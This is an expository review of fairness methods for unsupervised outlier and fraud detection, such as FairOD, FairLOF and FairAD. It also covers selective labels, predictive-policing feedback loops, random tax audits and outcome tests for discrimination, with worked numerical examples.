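Shekhar and colleagues reject quotas because using a person's group in the decision violates treatment parity and, they say, is unlawful in several fields. Deepak P and Abraham (2020), by contrast, write in *Fair Outlier Detection* that most regulations do not require hiding group membership from a detector. They consider quotas simple and effective for one attribute with a few values, such as gender, but impractical for several attributes at once. Nationality and ethnicity together can define more than 2,000 groups, while an office may have only a few hundred flags to assign. Most of the rare combinations would get no flags, however unusual their members were.

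### How FairOD works

FairOD, the detector that Shekhar and colleagues designed, aims for the same result as a quota without using anyone's group at the time of the decision. It is an autoencoder, so it scores people by reconstruction error. Training minimises

loss = α × reconstruction term + (1 − α) × parity term + γ × ranking term

where the developer chooses the weights α and γ.

The reconstruction term is the total error over all cases, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The parity term is the size of the correlation between outlier scores and group membership. With two groups, this correlation is zero exactly when both have the same average score. Equal averages do not guarantee equal flag rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 1, while in group B 90% of people score 0.5 and 10% score 5.5. Both averages are 1, but an office that flagged the 200 highest scores in the running example would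 flag only members of B. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that the term does not guarantee independence, but they found it worked well in practice.

The parity term also permits laziness, since the network could score B's members at random as long as the averages matched. To discourage this without labels, Shekhar and colleagues compare FairOD with a base detector, which is an ordinary autoencoder with no fairness terms. The ranking term penalises departures from the base detector's order within each group. For each group it calculates

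sum over members of (2^(base score) − 1) / log₂(1 + new rank)

and divides this by its largest possible value, which FairOD reaches if it keeps the base detector's order. The penalty is 1 minus the resulting fraction. If three people have base scores of 3, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers the fraction to 0.84, while swapping the last two lowers it only to 0.97. Changes at the top of the list cost the most, which makes sense because those are the people an office would flag.

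Only the parity and ranking terms use group membership, and they apply only during training, so FairOD scores a new person from their features alone. It can still adjust a group's scores through features that indicate membership. For example, in a test on tweets, the network could lower scores for African-American dialect only by responding to the words that mark it, so anyone else who used those words would get the same adjustment.

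The developer can also choose α and γ without labels. Shekhar and colleagues tried nine combinations on each dataset and kept the one that best balanced parity against agreement with the base ranking.

### What the ranking term assumes

Agreement with the base detector is a good substitute for equal true positive rates only if the base detector ranks positives equally well in every group. In the running example, suppose the base detector's top 10% for A contains 60% of A's positives, but its top 10% for B contains only 30% of B's. If FairOD copied both rankings exactly and flagged the top 10% of each group, the ranking penalty would be zero, but the true positive rate would be twice as high in A as in B.

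Shekhar and colleagues also suggest that parity and separation may no longer be incompatible, because FairOD enforces only a substitute for separation. They do not prove this, and it cannot be right when base rates differ, because the incompatibility applies to the flags a detector produces, regardless of its training objective.

### FairOD's results

The table compares FairOD with the ordinary autoencoder on six datasets. Each cell lists the larger group first. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so a detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

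| Data | Flag rates, autoencoder | Flag rates, FairOD | AUC, autoencoder | AUC, FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth1 (simulated) | 2.6%, 12.8% | 5.0%, 5.0% | 0.96, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Synth2 (simulated) | 3.6%, 8.1% | 5.0%, 5.0% | 0.62, 0.55 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Tweets, by dialect | 3.7%, 10.2% | 4.9%, 5.3% | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Credit, by age | 4.45%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 6.6% | 0.74, 0.75 | 0.74, 0.75 |
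| Adult (census), by gender | 3.6%, 4.3% | 5.0%, 5.1% | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Ads, random groups | 2.9%, 3.2% | 5.0%, 5.0% | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.72, 0.72 |

FairOD removed nearly all of the gap in flag rates in five datasets without a meaningful loss of AUC, but it hardly changed the gap in the Credit dataset. Customers aged 25 or under were still flagged at 1.4 times the rate of older customers, which fails the 80% rule, although Shekhar and colleagues write that FairOD achieves parity consistently across datasets. None of the other methods they tested brought the younger group's flag rate below 6.2% either.

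On Tweets, FairOD brought the flag rates within half a point of each other, but the detector was barely better than random. Its AUC was 0.57, meaning that an abusive tweet outscored an acceptable one only 57% of the time. Its average precision, the average of the precision at each true positive's place in the ranking, was 6.2%, compared with about 5% for a random order.

Without the ranking term, flag rates on Synth1 stayed almost equal (5.0% and 5.3%), but average precision fell from 82% to 60% in the larger group and from 76% to 52% in the smaller. The ranking term is meant to prevent a detector from equalizing flag rates while detecting outliers poorly. On Tweets, the parity term alone did not equalize flag rates, which were 3.3% and 11.7%, further apart than the ordinary autoencoder's.

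Synth1 also tests the assumption about the base ranking. The base detector ranked positives less well in the smaller group, where its average precision was 58%, than in the larger group, where it was 88%. FairOD raised the smaller group's average precision to 76%, which required changing the base detector's order.

The comparison with other methods is less reliable. Shekhar and colleagues tested four ways of reweighting or transforming the data before detection. In their published figures, three of the four have identical flag rates, AUC and average precision on both the Adult and Credit datasets, which may be an error.

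### Equal base rates in the test data

Shekhar and colleagues sampled or simulated the cases in all six datasets so that about 5% of each group were outliers. Their tests therefore did not include the unequal base rates that the classical impossibility results depend on.

When base rates are equal, success on one fairness measure brings success on others. If both groups in the running example had a base rate of 6%, a detector with a flag rate of 10% and a true positive rate of 60% in each would also have a precision of 36% and a false positive rate of 6.8% in each. It would satisfy parity, separation and sufficiency together. Shekhar and colleagues call it impressive that FairOD came close to equal average precision across groups without training for it. But average precision depends heavily on the base rate, so their sampling had removed a main reason for it to differ. Base-rate preservation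 was still impossible, because Claim 1 also holds when base rates are equal.

Equal base rates also explain how FairOD could equalise flag rates without losing accuracy. In Synth1, the ordinary autoencoder flagged 12.8% of a group in which about 5% were outliers, so more than half of those flags had to be wrong. Removing flags from that group could reduce false positives without losing any true positives. If 12.8% of the group had been outliers, cutting its flag rate to 5% would have missed most of them.

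The sampling suits the problem Shekhar and colleagues set out to solve, where a detector flags members of a minority too often even though they are no more likely to be positives. But an office without labels does not know whether it has that problem. In the full Adult data, the share of high earners differs between men and women by about 20 percentage points, and the sampling removed that difference.

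If FairOD achieved both of its aims in the running example, it would produce the detector described at the start, whose precision and false positive rates differ between groups. Neither gap would show up in the two quantities used to choose α and γ.

### Changing the distances in LOF

Deepak P and Abraham proposed a fair detector, FairLOF, shortly before FairOD. It modifies the distances that the local outlier factor (LOF) uses to measure how isolated a person is. If LOF flags too few members of the largest group, FairLOF shortens the distances between people in different groups. Members of small groups, who often have neighbours from other groups, then appear less isolated. If LOF flags too many members of the largest group, FairLOF lengthens those distances.

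For one attribute, the distance from a person to a neighbour in another group shrinks by

λ × (c + imbalance) × the person's group's share of the population

where λ sets the strength of the correction, c is a constant, and the imbalance is the difference between the largest group's share of the population and its share of LOF's flags. Suppose that A makes up 80% of the population but receives 60% of the flags, with λ at 0.5 and c at 1. For a member of B, which makes up 20% of the population, distances to members of A shrink by 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 = 12%. For a group that made up 1% of the same population, they would shrink by only 0.6%. Deepak P and Abraham included the last factor to avoid overcorrecting for very small groups, but it leaves those groups with almost no correction.

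FairLOF handles several attributes at once, each with many possible values. It needs to know each person's group to calculate the scores, so it violates treatment parity. Deepak P and Abraham also deliberately chose equal flag rates for cases where base rates might differ. They argue that groups should share the inconvenience of being classed as outliers in proportion to their size, even if someone believes that one group commits more crime.

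They tested FairLOF on census records, credit card customers and two small education datasets, measuring quality only by agreement with LOF because they had no outlier labels. On the census data, replacing about 28 of LOF's 500 flags brought the group mix of the flags about a third closer to that of the population. However, agreement with LOF is a useful measure only if LOF finds the right people. Song, Li and Liu later ran both methods on labelled data in *Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection* (2021). Both did slightly worse than chance, with AUCs below 0.5, at detecting high earners in the census data and defaults among the credit card customers.

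### Hiding the group from the detector

Zhang and Davidson's method, Deep Fair SVDD, uses adversarial training, in which two networks have opposing objectives. The first, a deep SVDD network, turns each person's features into a code and learns to place normal cases close to a centre. The second learns to predict the person's group from the code, while the first also learns to make those predictions wrong. If the codes contained no information about the group, the whole distribution of scores would be the same in both groups, which is a stronger condition than equal averages. Like FairOD, Deep Fair SVDD uses the group only in training.

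However, it trains only on normal cases, so an office would have to know in advance that everyone in its training data was innocent, which is itself a kind of label. If the method succeeds, innocent members of both groups get similar scores and therefore similar false positive rates. When base rates differ, a useful detector with equal false positive rates can still have unequal flag rates.

In the tests, Deep Fair SVDD spread its flags more evenly across groups than ordinary deep SVDD did. On COMPAS data, deep SVDD flagged 198 people in one racial group and 336 in the other, while Deep Fair SVDD flagged 263 and 271. On the celebrity photographs, Deep Fair SVDD flagged 980 women and 1,020 men, which removed most of the earlier gap. AUC rose slightly on the photographs, which Zhang and Davidson link to the equal base rates there, and fell slightly on the other three datasets. One of those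 three, the digits with inverted colours, also had equal base rates. Equal base rates therefore make it possible to gain fairness without losing accuracy, but do not guarantee it.

Song and colleagues combine an adversary with clustering. Their method, DCFOD, sorts people into ten clusters and scores each person by their distance from the nearest cluster's centre, divided by the distance of that cluster's farthest member. It trains on unlabelled data that includes outliers, giving less weight to people who already have high scores, and can score a person without knowing their group. They tested it on eight public datasets with 6% to 30% outliers. They do not report the groups' base rates or say whether they equalised them.

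They measured fairness by the difference in AUC between groups and by the difference between the group mix of the highest-scoring people and that of the whole dataset. The adversary reduced the first by 30% on average and the second by 10%. But a detector can do well on both measures while its precision differs greatly between groups. The first detector in the running example flags 10% of each group and has an AUC of 0.76 in A and 0.78 in B, yet its precision is 30% in A and 60% in B.

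*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) also judges fairness by comparing AUC between groups. It adapts an ensemble called DEAN, whose networks learn to give the same output for all normal cases. One adaptation adds a penalty for a difference between the two groups' losses, so it uses group membership only in training. The test, which the paper presents as a toy example, is to detect reoffenders in COMPAS data, with defendants divided into two groups at age 25. The paper uses AUC partly because it does not depend on the share of anomalies, but this also means that AUC cannot show the effects of unequal base rates. Other recent work, such as *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025), extends the problem to graphs, where the cases are linked to one another.

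### Reweighting several detectors

An office can change how it combines existing detectors instead of building a new one. In *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021) run 18 versions of LOF, isolation forest and a nearest-neighbour method, and combine their scores in the usual way into an original score for each person. They then choose a weight for each detector so that the weighted sums stay close to the original scores while the groups' average scores move closer together. People with high original scores count up to 2.7 times as much as those with low ones, so that the top of the ranking changes least. The weights are the same for everyone, so the office can score a new person without knowing their group.

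Like FairOD's parity term, this method equalises only averages. In most of the tests, AUC fell as the gap between averages shrank. One exception was a breast cancer dataset on which the original combinations, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.90, did worse than simply averaging the detectors, which gave 0.98. Six of the eight datasets had no demographic groups, so Liu and colleagues created groups and assigned cases to them in a way that produced bias. Tests on these six show that the method can remove bias its developers introduced, but provide little evidence about real groups.

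### A test with unequal base rates

In *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used test data in which the groups' base rates differed. The table compares their method, FairAD, with the other methods.

| Method | What it brings closer together | Needs the group to score a person | Base rates of the groups in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairOD | Average scores | No | Equal |
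| FairLOF | Group mix of flags and of population | Yes | Unknown, no outlier labels |
| Deep Fair SVDD | Codes of normal cases | No | Equal in two datasets, not reported in two |
| DCFOD | Codes of all cases | No | Not reported |
| Fairness-aware ensemble | Average scores | No | Not reported, groups mostly artificial |
| FairAD | Codes of all cases | No | Unequal |

FairAD changes an autoencoder in two ways. It adds a training term that makes the codes of the two groups more similar while spreading out the codes within each group. It also adjusts how much each group's errors count during training. If the network has learned to reconstruct the larger group but not the smaller, FairAD gives more weight to the smaller group's errors.

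Wu and colleagues' theorem is weaker than their claim that the first change guarantees group fairness. Under the theorem, the smaller group's error rate can exceed the larger group's by at most a measure of how much the groups' distributions differ, plus the two error rates of the best single rule for both groups. Making the codes identical would reduce that measure to zero. But any rule that used those codes would then flag both groups at the same rate, so by Zhao and Gordon's theorem its two error rates would add up to at least the difference in base rates.

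The experiments measure fairness by the gap in true positive rates, so they test for equal opportunity rather than parity. On handwritten digits from two sources, FairAD found 67% of the anomalies, with a gap of 3.7 percentage points between the sources. It did worse on data about people. On photographs of celebrities, it flagged 10.2% of the faces and found 11.9% of the anomalies, which is little better than chance.

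Wu and colleagues also ran FairOD, which had an AUC of about 0.5 on all four of their datasets. For the digits, they give the number of flags and true anomalies in each group, which is enough to calculate the other rates.

| | Base rate | Flag rate | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairOD, larger group | 11.3% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 12.6% |
| FairOD, smaller group | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
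| FairAD, larger group | 11.3% | 10.4% | 77.9% | 71.4% | 2.6% |
| FairAD, smaller group | 17.2% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 76.5% | 9.3% |

These counts do not fully match the averages that Wu and colleagues report elsewhere. By the counts, FairAD found 73% of the anomalies rather than 67%, and FairOD's gap in true positive rates was 2.4 points rather than 11.6. The difference between the two methods is still far larger than these discrepancies.

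FairOD's figures are close to those of random flagging. Its flag rates and error rates are nearly equal across groups, and its precision in each group is close to the base rate, so it nearly satisfies parity, separation and base-rate preservation but is almost useless as a detector. Results from Song and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does better. Its AUCs on their eight datasets ranged from 0.51 to 0.72, though they varied widely between runs on some datasets. In both studies, developers of a competing method ran FairOD, and they may have tuned it less carefully than their own method.

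FairAD is useful and comes fairly close to equal true positive rates, but it flags the smaller group at twice the rate of the larger one. The difference in base rates explains only part of this. FairAD flags normal digits in the smaller group at about 3.6 times the rate of those in the larger group, which comparing true positive rates does not reveal. Wu and colleagues had the labels needed to calculate these rates. An office using FairAD on unlabelled claims would know only that one group's flag rate was twice the other's.

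## What can be measured when only flagged cases are checked

When an office uses an outlier detector, its staff check the flagged cases and learn which are fraud, so they can calculate precision in each group. But they have no labels for unflagged people, and most fairness conditions depend on those labels. Checking a few hundred unflagged people at random can supply the missing figures without limiting whom the detector flags, though with a large margin of error.

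### The data each condition requires

| Data available | What the office can calculate | Conditions it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Flags and group membership | Flag rates | Statistical parity |
| The same, plus labels on flagged cases | Precision | Predictive parity |
| The same, plus labels on a random sample of unflagged cases | Base rates, true and false positive rates, share of positives among the unflagged | Better-than-random detection, base-rate preservation, ratio preservation, equal opportunity, separation, sufficiency |

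An assumption about base rates can replace some of the missing labels. Suppose the office knows a group's flag rate and is willing to guess its base rate. The number of true positives cannot exceed the number of positives or the number of flags, so

precision ≤ base rate / flag rate (and never more than 100%)

Precision is lowest if the flags fall on innocent people first. That gives a second limit:

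precision ≥ 1 − (1 − base rate) / flag rate (and never less than 0%)

For a rare property the second limit is nearly always zero, because innocent people outnumber the flags. The first limit is more useful. In the running example the flag rate is 10% in both groups. If the office believes that between 3% and 7% of A commit fraud, it can conclude before auditing anyone that precision in A is at most 70%, so at least 30% of A's flagged members are innocent. If it believes that B's base rate is between 6% and 14%, precision in B could be anything up to 100%.

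Auditing the flagged cases gives the true precisions, 30% in A and 60% in B, but only loose bounds on the base rates. The 240 positives found in A mean that its base rate is at least 3%. If flagged people are at least as likely to be positive as unflagged people, it is at most 30%. The same reasoning puts B's base rate between 6% and 60%. B's true base rate is twice A's, but these ranges would allow it to be anywhere from a fifth of A's to twenty times as high.

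When the property is rare, some rates can be estimated much more precisely than others. Suppose the office is confident that at most 10% of A and 20% of B are positives. A's false positive rate is 560 wrong flags divided by the number of innocent members, which is between 7,200 and 7,760, so the rate is between 7.2% and 7.8%. In B it is between 4.3% and 5.0%. The ranges do not overlap, so the office can conclude that separation fails without checking any unflagged people. It can also conclude that the detector beats random selection and does not preserve base rates, since precision is far above the assumed maximum base rate in both groups. But A's true positive rate is 240 divided by the number of positives, which is between 240 and 800, so the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100% and the office still cannot test equal opportunity.

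### Selective labels

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which cases have them. Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrated the problem with bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Medical statisticians had long studied a similar problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Doctors often know for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they sent that patient for a definitive test, and the patients they send differ from the rest.

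In the running example, if the office calculated error rates from its audited cases alone, the true positive rate and the false positive rate would both be 100%, because it audited only flagged people.

Selective labels also make it hard to judge a replacement detector. If a new detector flags 1,000 people and the old one flagged only 700 of them, the office has no labels for the other 300. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the system one wants to improve.

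Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection, but only under conditions that detectors tend not to meet. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming that selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that people with any given features have some chance of being selected. The first assumption may fail if a judge notices a defendant's manner in court, which the recorded features don't include. A detector with a fixed threshold violates the second, because it never selects people whose features put them below the threshold. That may be why *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) finds that standard corrections often fail even when decision-makers have no hidden information.

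Another approach is to fit a model to the labelled cases and use its predictions in place of the missing labels, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) does. In the running example, the model would have to extrapolate from 1,000 flagged people to 9,000 whom the detector had scored differently.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, avoids such guesses by using differences between decision-makers. A researcher starts with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the most labels because that judge released the most defendants. The researcher removes the released defendants whom a model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compares failures to return among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. This works if the judges receive similar cases. It can't be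 used in an office where one automatic threshold selects every case, because there are no differences between decision-makers.

### When audit results become training data

Shekhar and colleagues wanted flagged cases to preserve base rates because those cases often become training data for a later detector. Preserving base rates would not be enough to prevent the distortion they feared. Suppose an office audits people at random within each group, so its cases preserve the base rates of 5% and 10%. It starts with 800 audits in A and 200 in B. Each year after that, it divides 1,000 audits between the groups in proportion to the fraud it found in each the year before.

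In the first year the office finds 40 frauds in A and 20 in B on average, so B gets 333 audits in the second year, then 500, 667 and 800 in the next three, although its base rate has not changed. The office is treating the number of frauds found as a measure of how much fraud there is, but that number depends on where it looked. If it divided the frauds found by the audits done, it would get 5% for A and 10% for B every year.

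*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this kind of feedback with one police officer and two areas, here called north and south. An urn holds red balls for the north and black balls for the south. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

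The officer never learns that crime is equally common in both areas when it is, because the share of red balls settles at a random value whose probabilities depend on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If visits find crime 10% of the time in the north and 11% in the south, the share of visits to the south approaches 100%.

That limit can take a very long time to reach. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the south's share typically reaches 90% only after trillions of recorded crimes. The share rises faster when crime rates differ more or when old records are discarded. Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed after each round. By the end of 1,000 days, the simulated police were going only to the neighbourhood with more crime, although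 estimated drug use there justified only 56.7% of visits.

Residents report crimes regardless of where the officer goes, so their reports weaken the feedback loop. If reports and the officer's own discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of visits, which is close to the correct share. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both places.

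The remedy is to discount crimes discovered in places the police visit often. If the officer spends 90% of days in the north and the rest in the south, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered in the north and 10% of those discovered in the south. Weighting each discovery by one divided by the chance of a visit to that area has the same effect without discarding records. In the simulations, the police then learned each area's correct share of crime, though the method requires them to visit every area sometimes.

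Biased selection does not always produce a model with the same bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the direction of the model's bias depends on how the developer treats people without labels. Suppose half the people in a group act calm and have a 2% chance of carrying contraband, while the other half act nervous and have a 20% chance. Police see this behavior but do not record it. The table compares officers who search anyone with a risk above 10% with officers so biased against the group that they search everyone in it.

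| What the developer trains the model to predict | Result with a 10% threshold | Result when officers search everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using searched people only | 20% | 11% |
| Contraband, counting unsearched people as innocent | 10% | 11% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |

In the first row, the more biased officers are against the group, the safer it looks, because they search more of its low-risk members. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the other two rows, the model inherits the bias. Rambachan and Roth's result assumes that officers record what they find, without planting or ignoring evidence.

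The office in the running example faces the same choice. If it trains a model only on flagged people, the fraud rates in the training data are 30% in A and 60% in B. If it also includes everyone else and counts them as innocent, the rates are 3% and 6%. The true rates, 5% and 10%, lie between these, but the office cannot work them out from audits of flagged people alone. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own selections may never reveal them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an example in which, once the model is in use, all the cases with visible labels have the same features and the same outcome.

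### Random checks among unflagged people

To estimate the base rates, the office can check a random sample of the people it did not flag. In the running example, A has 7,200 unflagged members and B has 1,800. If the office checks 180 of them in A and 90 in B, each person checked represents 40 unflagged members in A and 20 in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found among flagged people | 240 | 120 |
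| Unflagged people checked | 180 | 90 |
| Positives expected among them | 4 | 4 |
| Unflagged people each one represents | 40 | 20 |
| Estimated positives in the group | 240 + 160 = 400 | 120 + 80 = 200 |
| Estimated base rate | 5% | 10% |
| Standard error | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |

This is the same weighting that corrects the police records. Everyone above the threshold is certain to be checked, so they have a weight of 1, while unflagged people have a small but known chance of being checked. The estimates will be right on average whichever people the detector flags and however precise it is.

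The estimates are imprecise because each depends on about four positives found in a sample. A 95% range for the ratio of the two base rates would be about 1.2 to 3.4. The true positive rate is just as uncertain. If the sample in A contained two positives, the office would estimate that its detector finds 75% of A's fraud, and if it contained six, 50%. Both results are quite likely when the true figure is 60%, so a test of equal opportunity on this sample could easily show a large gap where none exists or miss a real one.

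Using the labels from flagged cases still helps a good deal in estimating base rates. Without them, estimates from 180 random members of A and 90 of B would have standard errors of 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points. To halve the errors in the table, the office would need about 1,080 random checks, more than its 1,000 audits of flagged people. These random checks would find about 32 positives, and everyone else checked would be innocent.

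### Combining the search for revenue with estimation

Henderson and colleagues measured this trade-off on American tax returns that the IRS had chosen at random for audit. Every return had a known audit result, so they could simulate any method of selection. In each simulated year, they used a method to choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and estimate the average underpayment across the full set.

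Their own method sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment, picks a bin at random, with riskier bins more likely, and then picks a return at random within that bin. It weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. The table compares this method with three others. Bias is how far the estimates were off on average, and spread is their standard deviation, both as percentages of the true figure.

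| Method | Underpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random selection within risk bins | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Selecting audits within bins found more than three times as much money as purely random audits, and its estimates of the average had almost no bias. But those estimates varied so much that a single one would typically be off by about 31%. The typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 19% for always choosing the highest predictions and 10% for mixing in some random audits. Those two methods estimate the average from a model's predictions, so their estimates vary less but can be consistently wrong.

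Henderson and colleagues still consider the biased methods unacceptable for many public uses. Averaging over several years reduces random error but not bias, and federal guidance from 2018 required agencies to produce statistically valid estimates of improper payments. The binned method is less precise partly because of the study's design, in which it uses only the current year's audits while the models are also trained on earlier years.

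### Racial disparity in tax audits

Random audits can also help explain a gap in flag rates. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The result is a range because the IRS does not record race. The researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood, then calculated lower and upper limits for the gap. They checked the assumptions behind these limits against North Carolina voter records, which include race.

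Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Ordinary audits could not show whether higher rates of underpayment among Black claimants explained this difference, because the IRS had chosen whom to audit.

Elzayn and colleagues therefore added 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. For each group and each level of underpayment, they calculated

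audit rate at that level = share of audited returns at that level × group's audit rate / share of all returns at that level

Ordinary audits show what share of audited claimants fall at each level of underpayment, and random audits show what share of all claimants do. With only two levels, fraud and no fraud, the audit rate among fraud cases is the true positive rate, which equals precision times flag rate divided by base rate. The IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others at every level, including no underpayment, so differences in how much people underpaid could not account for the whole gap in audit rates.

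The random audits also made it possible to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The table shows what would happen if the IRS audited the same share of claimants (1.45%) but ranked them differently.

| Ranking | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
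| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the detector is meant to find. Black claimants more often claimed children who did not meet the rules, which leads to overpaid credits. The people with the largest underpayments were disproportionately non-Black and had usually hidden business income. The IRS's main programme for these audits looked for overclaimed credits. In the theorems' terms, the agency's choice of Y determined which group had the higher base rate.

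Prediction errors widened the gap from 1.1 percentage points, with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, to 1.75. Changing the target would also cost the IRS more, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, against $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues found that the extra underpayment detected would still far exceed the extra cost.

### Outcome tests

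When random checks are impossible, investigators often have only flag rates and precision. Police, for instance, need a legal ground to search a car, so nobody knows how many unsearched drivers were carrying contraband. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the success rates of decisions across groups, a method called an outcome test. Under this test, if searches of one group find contraband less often, the inference is that officers search that group on weaker suspicion.

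An outcome test therefore checks for predictive parity and treats unequal precision as a sign of a double standard. But a single standard can also produce unequal precision. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) imagine that each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone with a risk above 10%, they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against black drivers, although the officers used the same threshold for both groups.

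The standard determines how suspicious someone must be for officers to search them, while precision is an average over everyone they search. Most of those people may be far above the threshold, and how far depends on how risk is distributed in their group. This problem, called infra-marginality, also arises in the running example. If flagged people have a 30% risk in A and a 60% risk in B, and everyone else has a risk below 5%, a single threshold of 25% produces exactly those flags. An outcome test would wrongly conclude that the office holds A to a harsher standard.

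Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the thresholds directly, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They assumed that the distribution of risk follows a particular family of curves, and found the curves and thresholds that best reproduced the search and success rates across all the departments together.

| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
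|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The outcome test suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, but the estimated search threshold for Asian drivers is close to that for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which the outcome test would treat as a sign of discrimination against white drivers. The estimated thresholds, 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, instead suggest discrimination against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure which test is right about Raleigh, since the estimates depend on the assumed curves.

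Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a simpler solution that uses both flag rates and precision. If officers search one group more often than another and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, the first group faces a lower search threshold, provided that the groups' risks have a monotone likelihood ratio. Under this condition, which Camp used for scores, one group becomes steadily more over-represented as risk rises.

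The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the group's threshold is not lower. If the group has the lower base rate, fewer of its members are above any given threshold, so officers could not search it more often. If it has the higher base rate, its members above any given threshold are at least as risky on average as the other group's, so searches of it could not succeed less often.

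When applied to 2.8 million stops in California, the combined test found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. It would be inconclusive for the detector in the running example, because its flag rates are equal. The DWP's advances model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 more often and with lower precision than those aged 35 to 44, so both measures point the same way. If the condition holds there, the model flags older applicants at a lower level of risk than younger ones.

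Without the condition, two tests can be wrong even when they agree. Simoiu and colleagues describe a case in which officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and 39% and 44% of those searches succeed. Search thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second could produce these figures. If risk varied more widely within the second group, so could thresholds of 30% and 25%, which would mean discrimination against the second group.

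Gaebler and Goel checked the condition on data about loans, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that it held approximately. But their risk estimates are missing the same outcomes as the tests, because lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant.

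## Arguments over which condition to give up

An office with enough labels can find out which fairness conditions its detector breaks, but it still has to decide which ones matter. Philosophers, statisticians and city officials have defended different choices.

### Sharing the burden of audits

Shekhar and colleagues treat an audit as a burden. One of their examples is police stopping and frisking people whom a surveillance system flags as unusual. They add that because the number of audits is limited, over-policing a minority means under-policing everyone else. Their appeal to luck egalitarianism implies that people should not face more audits because of a race or sex they did not choose.

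This argument is strongest when base rates are equal. Shekhar and colleagues call a minority's extra flags unjust provided that minority status is unrelated to what the detector is looking for. If fraud is twice as common in group B, some of B's extra flags fall on people who chose to commit fraud, and luck egalitarians usually don't count the results of free choices as bad luck. Being audited while innocent is bad luck, but equal flag rates do not equalise that risk. In the running example, the detector that flags 10% of each group flags 7.4% of A's innocent members and 4.4% of B's. The appeal to luck therefore seems to support equal false positive rates instead. A defender of parity could reply that poverty drives some fraud, or that B's higher recorded rate reflects where officials have looked in the past.

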